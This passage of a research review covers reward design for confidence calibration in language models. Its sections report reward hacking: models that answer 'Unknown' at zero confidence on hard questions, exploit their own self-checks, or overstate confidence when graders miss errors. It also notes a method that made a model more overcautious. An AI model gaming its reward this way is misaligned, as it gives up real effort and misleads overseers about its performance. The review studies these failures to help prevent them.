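| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues tested the log reward on an artificial task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the log reward, it did so nearly every time. With the RLCR reward, it kept making predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

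The same log reward caused no collapse on realistic questions. A model trained with it was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and its calibration was only slightly worse. A reward that can be exploited in theory may still work if training never produces the behavior that exploits it.

Log rewards are also attractive because they work like bets. A model that reports confidence q is in effect splitting a sum of money between "right" and "wrong" in the proportions q and 1 − q, and keeping only the part placed on the correct outcome. Its log score is the logarithm of the fraction it keeps. If it bets everything on "right" and is wrong, it keeps nothing, and its score is minus infinity. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel et al., 2025) trained models with a log reward that limits this loss by clipping extreme confidences. The reward includes no separate term for correctness, so if it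 is applied to the whole output, it gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Applying it only to the text about confidence avoids this, because the reward then doesn't influence the answer.

### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs they needed, a third had one, and a third had neither, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and its confidence in it.

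The experiments compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR. The RLVR model had to state its confidence, which its training had never asked it to do. The experiments also tested four ways of estimating confidence in the RLVR model's answers without asking the model. Two used a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether each answer was right, one used a linear probe on hidden states, and one used the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives results on new HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and averages over six sets of questions unlike the training data.

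| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, second model (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, second model (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
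| RLVR, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) claimed to be almost certain of every answer, so its expected calibration error (ECE) equaled its error rate. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with hardly any loss of accuracy, and it didn't need a second model.

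The improvement in discrimination was smaller. On HotpotQA, RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 was below the 0.72 for token probabilities. Its Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy could have scored 0.24 by always stating 62% confidence. Most of the fall in ECE therefore came from matching overall confidence to accuracy. RLCR discriminated much better on questions with some paragraphs removed (AUROC 0.80), probably because a missing paragraph is an obvious reason for doubt.

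The six other sets show how far the learned confidence travels.

| Questions | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
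| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

RLCR's calibration was excellent on trivia, where accuracy happened to be close to that on HotpotQA. Elsewhere its confidence rose and fell with accuracy, but by far too little. If its calibration errors on each set were all in the same direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%. RLVR had the better ECE on CommonsenseQA only because always giving full confidence looks well calibrated when nearly all the answers are right.

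Giving every question in a set the same confidence, equal to RLCR's accuracy on that set, would have produced an average Brier score of 0.17, better than RLCR's 0.21. This isn't a practical alternative, because nobody would know those accuracies in advance, but it shows that the model had learned more about its general reliability on questions like HotpotQA's than about what it knows elsewhere.

### Where the improvement comes from

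RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately by adding the analysis to the RLVR model and removing it from the RLCR model. Adding the analysis reduced RLVR's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were 113 tokens long instead of 249.

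The analysis may still contain useful information. The researchers trained new classifiers to judge answers, some with RLCR's analyses and some with ordinary RLVR responses. The analyses improved the classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference at 7 billion. Apparently, small classifiers need the analysis to find weak points in a solution that a large one can detect without it.

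Training the answer and the confidence together also seems to matter. The researchers started from the finished RLVR model and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, as Stangel and colleagues had suggested. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the same as a threshold penalty at 50%, since subtracting 0.5 and doubling gives 1, 0 and −1. When they told this model not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. The model had never been trained to state a number, so this isn't a fair test of abstention training.

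On mathematics, a separate judge estimated confidence at least as well as RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems, RLVR and RLCR were both right about 73% of the time, and RLCR had the lower ECE (0.10 against 0.26). A second model judging RLVR's answers also had an ECE of 0.10, and its AUROC was 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.78 only when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

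This extra step lowered accuracy on subjects other than maths to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then entered a seemingly random number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The basic result holds for other models, though the size of the gain varies. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE of OLMo 2 7B from 0.38 to 0.09, but it reduced that of the newer Qwen3 8B only from 0.36 to 0.23. On the six other datasets, OLMo's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and Qwen3's from 0.29 to 0.17.

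### Confidence across several answers

If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidence in each distinct one. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, where the model could still be confident in contradictory answers. RLVR's totals were much further off. Weighting each sampled answer's vote by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

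In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to give several answers at once, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. When only one answer can be right, another part of the reward keeps the confidences from adding up to more than 100%. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, the model might suggest tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, which is more useful to a doctor than tuberculosis at 40% alone.

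On medical cases, a set of three answers contained more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from an RLCR model (0.77 against 0.65 on average) and used less than half as many tokens. Whether listing alternatives improved the first answer depended on the task. The first diagnosis in the set was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer, but on programming tasks the first answer's accuracy rose from 27% to 48%.

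### Which rewards can't be gamed?

The squared error in RLCR is one of many possible penalties. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards make an honest best effort the best policy. They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Such a reward is safe from gaming if it meets these conditions:

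- As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- At every confidence c, the slopes satisfy c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0.
- At zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If an answer has probability c of being right, stating a confidence slightly above c raises the reward at a rate of f′(c) when the answer is right and lowers it at a rate of −g′(c) when it is wrong. The equation for the slopes keeps the model honest by making these changes cancel on average. Otherwise, the model could earn more reward by overstating or understating its confidence.

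If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, the model never gains by becoming less accurate. As its chance of being right increases, its expected reward changes at a rate of f(c) − g(c), the reward for a right answer at confidence c minus the reward for a wrong one. This difference only increases with confidence, so if it isn't negative at zero confidence, it isn't negative anywhere. The RLCR reward just meets this condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. With twice the Brier score, the reward doesn't meet it, because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The log reward misses it by more, since a right answer at zero confidence earns minus infinity.

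Ordinary RLVR also passes, but only weakly. It always rewards a better answer, but the reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. For honesty to be strictly better than any alternative, f must strictly increase and g must strictly decrease as the stated confidence goes from 0 to 1.

### Models that gave up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of maths problems, and the HotpotQA questions again have some paragraphs removed. The table gives accuracy after training.

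| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

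The HotpotQA results match the theory well. With a doubled Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer should earn more reward when the chance of being right is below 50%. With the log reward, this should happen below about 65%. Compared with training for correctness only, the doubled penalty led to 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. The log reward led to 68% and 90% fewer. Some of the models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. This failure is hard to notice during training because overall accuracy can keep rising while the model stops trying to answer the questions it finds difficult.

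The theory doesn't predict when a model will find the trick. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right less than a third of the time, yet doubling the penalty did almost no damage. On DeepMath, the same reward wiped out its accuracy. Damani and colleagues' larger model kept trying when trained with the log reward on similar HotpotQA questions, so the outcome may depend on the model as well as the data.

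Log rewards can be made safe. Tan and colleagues reduced the log score's weight to about 0.19 and kept the model from stating a confidence below about 0.5%. With these limits, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, and they found no sign that the model gamed the reward.

### A scoring rule as many thresholds at once

Threshold penalties and scoring rules look like different solutions, but Tan and colleagues show that they are closely related. Imagine that a model answers the same question under every threshold t from 0 to 1, with the penalty t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If it states confidence c, it answers under every threshold below c and abstains under the rest. Give each threshold a weight w(t) and add up the results. A right answer then earns

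f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

and a wrong answer earns

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

The weights w(t) = 2(1 − t) give f(c) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which together are the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR is therefore equivalent to testing the model under every threshold at once, with more weight on the lenient ones.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions has this form, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers regardless of confidence. So developers who choose a safe scoring rule also choose how much each threshold matters. Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning uses this construction, starting from the thresholds.

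### Rewards that lean one way

Weighting every threshold equally gives f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. It puts more weight than RLCR on strict thresholds, where mistakes are penalized heavily, so overconfidence loses more reward than underconfidence. They also designed two adjustable families of rewards, one with milder penalties for overconfidence and the other with milder penalties for underconfidence. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating 50% or 90% confidence when its true chance of being right is 70%.

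| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning towards overconfidence (setting 4) | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Leaning towards underconfidence (setting 4) | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

All these rewards make 70% the best confidence to state, so a perfectly trained model would behave the same under every one except the first. Real training is imperfect, so each reward's leaning affects which errors remain. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with three small models, confidence generally fell relative to accuracy down this list. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to format its answers properly.

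A developer of a medical system might prefer the errors left by the hybrid, but the hybrid can lower accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5 3B was right 33.1% of the time with the hybrid, 51.1% with RLCR and 53.1% with correctness only. The hybrid can't be gamed, so deliberate failure shouldn't explain the drop. One possible reason is that the reward for attempting difficult problems, though it points in the right direction, is too small to learn from. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under correctness only.

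### The check has to be right

Every proof so far assumes that the check correctly marks each answer as right or wrong. A check that misses errors inflates the model's confidence, as lenient raters do, and can also lead the model to choose a worse answer.

When the check misses some errors, RLCR can reward a model for giving a worse answer with too much confidence. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the check would catch it if it were wrong. Another has a 60% chance of being right, but the check misses half of such errors, so the answer passes 80% of the time. Under RLCR, the average reward is 0.49 for the first answer and 0.64 for the second, so the best policy is to give the second and state 80% confidence. Threshold penalties have the same weakness. If the check misses half of all errors, a penalty meant to make answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence makes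 it worthwhile above 50%.

Checks can also be too strict. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA training, an answer counted as right only if it matched the answer key exactly. One of their examples is a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, for which the correct answer is listed as "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Many people would give that at least partial credit, but it gets none under exact matching.

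Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers for their maths training, because errors in checking can make training unstable. On four of the six other test sets, they used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to compare answers with the answer key. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes accept a confident wrong answer. Tan and colleagues list errors in checking among the limits of their work, along with partly right answers, which their theory doesn't cover.

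These rewards therefore work best on short questions with known answers. For other questions, correctness has to be judged some other way.

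## Can a model's own judgements serve as the training signal?

When there is no answer key, a developer can have the model judge its own answers. This requires no human rater and, in some designs, no answer key at any stage, so only compute limits how many answers can be graded. The judgements also depend on the particular model's knowledge, which human demonstrations and ratings rarely do. Training could draw on hidden states, P(True) and agreement among repeated answers, which all carry some information about which answers are right.

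These methods differ in what they reward. Some reward confidence, so training favours whichever answer the model is surest of. Others reward the model for correctly predicting how well it has done. Another approach trains a small scoring layer on the model's hidden states and rewards answers that score well.

### Rewarding the most confident answer

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, rank a model's answers by its confidence in them and then treat the ranking as if people had made it. Their name for this is RLSF.

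For each question, the model generates ten lines of reasoning, one from each of its ten most probable first tokens, and always chooses the most probable token after that. The researchers measure confidence only over the tokens of the final answer in each line. At each of these tokens, they subtract the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, then average the gaps. If an answer has two tokens, and the top two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.06 for the first and 0.80 and 0.14 for the second, its confidence is (0.84 + 0.66)/2 = 0.75.

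An answer in which the model has more confidence ranks above one with a confidence of 0.40, and the two become a training pair with the first preferred. The rest works like RLHF, with either PPO or DPO. Nobody checks whether the preferred answer is right. The method relies on an earlier finding that models tend to be surer of answers they reach by reasoning, and that these answers are more often correct.

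Van Niekerk and colleagues first tested their reward models on the maths part of RewardBench, where the models agreed with the human choice on 76% and 81% of pairs, compared with about 97% for the best reward models trained on preference data. Confidence is therefore a usable stand-in for a maths grader, though it picks the wrong answer in about one pair in five.

The table shows what happened to the language models.

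| Model and questions | Accuracy before | After PPO | After DPO | ECE before | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, simple arithmetic problems | 79.4% | 78.1% | 71.6% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school maths | 53.7% | 58.6% | 50.7% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple arithmetic problems | 98.1% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school maths | 85.6% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
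| Gemma 2, easy science | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Phi-2, common sense | 54.5% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

van Niekerk and colleagues say that RLSF improved calibration on every task without harming accuracy, but the figures are more mixed than that. With PPO, ECE fell in four rows and rose slightly in two. With DPO, it rose in five of the six. The researchers did not measure AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the trained models got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

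Much of the gain in accuracy was also available without training. When the untrained models generated ten answers and kept the one with the highest confidence, they scored 58.5% and 89.2% on school maths, about the same as after PPO. The advantage of training was speed, because a trained model needs to generate only one answer.

In one example, the model became less confident in a wrong answer after training. When asked what you gain by thinking hard about a new subject, it chose "fatigue" over "knowledge" both before and after training, but its probability for "fatigue" fell from 0.993 to 0.712. This drop seems odd, since the training rewarded confidence. It may be because the reward model scores the text of an answer, so the language model gets no direct reward for assigning a higher probability to the same words.

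### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) presents RLMF, a method that rewards a model for accurately judging its own performance. The model states a confidence between 0 and 1 after each sentence of its answer. The goal is faithful calibration, which means that these numbers match the model's intrinsic confidence.

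To estimate intrinsic confidence, a separate model compares each sentence with other sampled answers to the same question, normally 20. An answer that agrees with the sentence counts 1, one that contradicts it counts 0, and one that does neither counts 0.5. If 12 answers agree, 4 contradict and 4 do neither, the intrinsic confidence is (12 + 2)/20 = 0.70. The faithfulness reward is the average over sentences of 1 − (c − g)², where c is a sentence's stated confidence and g is its intrinsic confidence. This has the same form as a Brier reward, but it compares stated confidence with agreement among the model's answers instead of with whether the sentence is true.

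The self-assessment comes next. The researchers show the model its own answer and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that the stated confidences match its true internal confidence. They compare this prediction with the model's actual faithfulness, which is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.1 of the intrinsic one. The accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

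In GRPO, an answer's advantage is how far its reward exceeds the group's average. RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + Z, but only for answers whose faithfulness reward is above average. For below-average answers, that part is negative, so multiplying it would penalize an accurate self-assessment more than an inaccurate one.

Suppose an answer has two sentences. The model states a confidence of 0.70 in the first, which matches its intrinsic confidence, and 0.90 in the second, where its intrinsic confidence is 0.60. The faithfulness reward is 1 − (0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.955, or 11.46 points at the weight of 12 that Liu and colleagues use. If the group averages 10.86 points, this answer is 0.60 above average. One of the two stated confidences is within 0.1 of the intrinsic confidence, so the answer's actual faithfulness is 0.5.

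| Predicted faithfulness | Z | Multiplier | Faithfulness part of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 1.15 |
| 1.0 (overconfident) | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.05 |
| None (plain reinforcement learning) | – | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In this case, an accurate self-assessment is rewarded only slightly more than an overconfident one. Most of the difference from plain reinforcement learning is a boost that both receive. Liu and colleagues tested many variants, but none with a fixed multiplier in place of 1 + Z, so their results don't separate the benefit of self-assessment from the benefit of putting more weight on the most faithful answers.

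The next table gives averages over ten sets of questions. A model whose stated confidences are unrelated to its intrinsic ones gets a faithfulness score of 0.5.

| Model | Faithfulness before | Plain RL | RLMF | Accuracy before | Plain RL | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 31% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 57% | 41% | 56% |
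| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 49% | 37% | 50% |

The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. That figure comes from Qwen3 8B, which standard reinforcement learning made less faithful than it was before training. On the other three models, the improvement was about 9%. Standard reinforcement learning also often made models write gibberish. RLMF largely avoided this, which is useful but isn't the same as better self-knowledge.

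Other parts of the recipe also contributed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,800 of its own answers from all ten tasks, labelled with measured intrinsic confidences. They also had each model rate how well its wording matched its confidence on candidate training questions, then trained it on the 1,000 questions it rated highest and the 1,000 lowest. RLMF reached 0.84 on Llama and 0.83 on Qwen3 8B with these questions, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 with randomly chosen ones.

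RLMF is sensitive to its settings. Changing the multiplier from 1 + Z to 2 + Z lowered Llama's faithfulness to 0.76 and its accuracy to 22%. Applying the multiplier to every answer, including the less faithful ones, gave a faithfulness of 0.69 and an accuracy of 19%. Anyone using RLMF for another task would probably have to tune it again.

RLMF also depends on an answer key. A language model compares each answer with the correct one, and RLMF uses the result to compute two more rewards, one for correctness and one for factual calibration, each with a weight of 1. In a preliminary test on Llama, removing the correctness reward lowered accuracy from 39% to 27%.

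Even with those labels, the confidence that the model learned to report faithfully didn't always predict well whether its answers were correct. After RLMF, Llama's intrinsic confidence had a Brier score of 0.26, while a constant confidence equal to its average accuracy, 0.41, would have scored a better 0.24. Qwen3 8B did better, scoring 0.19 against 0.25 for the equivalent constant.

### Scoring answers from hidden states

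In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* (August 2026), the blogger kalomaze described training Qwen3 8B to express doubt when asked about people who don't exist. The experiment used detailed questions about invented researchers, which Qwen usually answered with made-up details, and questions about real people with popular Wikipedia pages.

To get hedged answers, kalomaze started Qwen's reply with a note that it didn't recognise the name, let Qwen continue, and then deleted the note. In training pairs about invented people, the hedged answer was ranked above a fabricated one. In pairs about real people, a confident answer that Qwen had written when given Wikipedia text was ranked above a hedged one. A reward model therefore couldn't succeed just by favouring hedges.

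The reward model was a frozen copy of Qwen with one added linear layer, trained to turn the hidden state of a single token into a score. It ranked the pairs with 100% accuracy.

| Questions about | Average score, preferred answers | Average score, rejected answers | Predicted preference at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.08 | 0.36 | 85% |
| Invented people | 1.88 | 0.50 | 80% |

In the first attempts at reinforcement learning with this score, Qwen became more likely to deny knowing real people. The training data had unequal numbers of real and invented people, and the reward rose with the score without limit. For the next version, kalomaze balanced the two groups and rewarded Qwen for matching the spread of scores among the preferred answers, so exceeding it brought no benefit. Over about 300 steps, Qwen learned to question whether invented people existed and still answered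 questions about real ones. Because kalomaze made both changes at once, it isn't clear which was needed. The first failure fits the earlier point that rankings alone don't determine how cautious a model should be.

The post also defends pairwise comparison more generally. On this view, reward models have a bad name because developers trained them on noisy human preferences, and the method itself is sound if the pairs are well built. In theory, a reward model trained on pairs learns, up to a constant,

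score = log(frequency among preferred answers / frequency among rejected answers)

An answer that is four times as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones scores log 4, or about 1.39. The formula doesn't include human approval, so what the score measures depends on how the developer chose the two sets. A continuous score also helps when the model almost never shows the desired behaviour, because one fabrication can score slightly better than another. A pass-or-fail grader would give both zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

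The argument is convincing for these pairs, because it is easy to establish whether a famous person exists. But the two groups are extremes, and the experiment left out people who are real but obscure. Many of the fabrications that matter in practice are about such people. A score that tracked fame would have worked just as well here, but training on it would teach a model to say it doesn't know minor figures even when it has some information about them.

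### When a model is consistently wrong

All these methods start from signals inside the model, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often this happens. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, the expert-level science test, at least 80% of the full-size model's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, and the model was slightly more accurate.

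The errors were systematic. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran the full-size model got a confidently wrong answer. Part of the agreement came from the model's bias toward certain positions in the list of options. Asking a different company's model might not help much, since two of the three Claude models that Ding checked shared wrong answers with GPT more often than chance would predict. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models get many more of these questions right, so the 48% figure doesn't apply to them.

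If training rewards agreement, errors like these can become permanent. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse training in which a model earns 1 point for giving its own most common answer. This sharpens the model's probabilities just as other rewards do, and the effect compounds because each round starts where the last one ended. With a drift penalty of β = 1, the best policies in successive rounds raise an answer's probability from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, whether or not the answer is right. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, provided that it stays the most common and each step makes it more likely. They extend the analysis to rewards based on token probabilities, and list RLSF among these.

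In one test, researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident output. In 22 cases, training only made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, rewarding the model's majority answer worked as well as using an answer key at first. Then accuracy fell while the model's reward for agreeing with itself kept rising. Better settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps. *No Free Lunch* (2025) likewise found that such rewards help early in training, and that they do little for models that have already been instruction-tuned.

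Liu and colleagues argue that RLMF avoids this limit because it rewards judgements about confidence instead of confidence itself. Their experiments can't show whether they are right, because RLMF also uses correctness labels and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later decline.

This objection doesn't always hold. When He and colleagues trained on 128 problems or fewer, they found no collapse over 600 steps. Even when they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, training improved its scores on two maths competitions. Strengthening an error on one problem evidently doesn't have to make the model worse at others.

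That result is less reassuring for self-knowledge than for accuracy. The model came to answer those 32 problems consistently but got all of them wrong. Its confidence, estimated from repeated samples, would then have been close to 100% on every one.

RLSF is less exposed to this problem, because it ranks answers from a frozen model and the ranking doesn't change during training. He and colleagues also didn't test RLSF's measure of confidence. But a wrong answer ranked highest for confidence still becomes a preferred answer. RLSF can also strengthen other habits this way. When van Niekerk and colleagues applied it to prompts that test for excessive caution, Gemma 2 became even more cautious, and they warn that the method could reinforce harmful tendencies too.

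### How much comes from outside the model

RLSF uses almost no outside information during training. Developers choose the questions and the starting model, and use answer keys only to measure the results. If a confident error enters the training pairs, the method cannot remove it.

RLMF's correctness labels could do so in principle, but their weight is small. Consider a one-sentence answer with intrinsic confidence g and a true chance p of being right. The weights of 12 for faithfulness and 1 for factual calibration, before any multiplier, make the best confidence to state

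c = (12g + p)/13

If every sample repeats the same false claim, then g = 1 and p = 0, and the model does best by stating 92%. The reward for being right doesn't help, because there is no correct sample for GRPO to reinforce. A developer could give the labels more weight, but that would somewhat reduce faithfulness.

In the hidden-state experiment, the outside information is the list of which people exist. The reward model uses it to learn when an answer should hedge, but the pairs about real people only compare confident answers with hedges, never a true detail with a false one. A wrong date in a confident answer about a real person therefore might not lower the score. In an example kalomaze gives from outside the training topic, the trained model correctly rejected a user's false claim and then garbled an unrelated detail.

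A model's own judgement is a safer training signal when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. trained small Qwen3 models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and checked it, and its verdict served as the reward. After about 200 steps, the model began to exploit its own checking and its verdicts became less accurate, but they recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. Rewarding the model's verdicts worked much better than rewarding its confidence. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned version rose from above 60% to above 80%.

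The puzzle suits this approach because anyone who can do arithmetic can verify a solution. But when a model checks from memory where a minor poet grew up, it relies on the same memory that produced its answer, so a false belief will usually pass.

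## Can models learn what they know by playing with copies of themselves?

Copies of a model share its false beliefs, but they can differ in other ways, such as which documents they can search. One copy may then have to rely on another's answer. If that answer sounds more certain than it should, both copies can lose reward.

In self-play, copies of one model interact during training, and the result determines their reward. For example, suppose two copies answer a question for a third that can't look anything up. One has found a useful document and is right 90% of the time, while the other is guessing and is right 30% of the time. If both sound certain, the third copy has to pick at random and is right 60% of the time. If the guesser says it is guessing, the third copy can take the other answer and be right 90% of the time. When all three earn a point for a correct final answer, admitting the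 guess raises each copy's average reward by 0.3 points, without anyone having to label the guess as uncertain.

### One asker and two helpers

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t lie to your friends*, turned this idea into a method called collaborative self-play. They worked at Google DeepMind and used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. In their game, an asker with no search tool gets help from two helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other can search PubMed, a database of biomedical research. All three run on the same weights and differ only in their prompts and tools. At each turn, a copy picks one of these actions:

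- Ask sends the question to both helpers. Only the asker can do this.
- Search looks up the question, word for word, in the helper's own collection.
- Answer gives an answer marked as confident.
- Hedge gives a best guess marked as unsure.

The asker sees both replies and their markings, but not which helper sent each one, and then gives the final answer. In one example, the question is where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. The first helper searches and answers "Forges de Pompey", while the second tentatively answers Australia. The asker chooses the first reply, which is correct.

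The reward is the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one, measured by an F1 score from 0 to 1, minus a small penalty for each search. The whole group shares this reward, which doesn't depend directly on whether a helper answered or hedged.

A helper can also guess confidently and be right by luck, and training on that game would reinforce confident guessing. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore played 32 games per question and grouped them by the sequence of actions the helpers took. Suppose both helpers answer from memory in ten of the games and the final answer is right once, for an average of 0.1. In eight other games, one helper searches, the other hedges, and the final answer is right six times, for an average of 0.75 before the penalty for searching. The method picks the second sequence because its average is higher, and trains the model on the best game that followed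 it. This leaves out the lucky guess, even though it scored as well as any single game. The researchers ran this process three times, each time starting from the newly trained model.

### Why the weaker player should hedge

Eisenstein and colleagues also analysed a simpler two-player game. Each player either searches and then answers confidently, or guesses and hedges. If only one player answers confidently, the asker takes that answer. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random. Both players earn 1 point if the final answer is right, and any player that searched receives a penalty.

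Suppose player 1 is right 90% of the time after searching and player 2 only 40% of the time. Each is right 30% of the time when guessing, and each search carries a penalty of 0.05. The table shows average rewards, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 searches | Player 2 hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 searches | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.90 |
| Player 1 hedges | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.30 |

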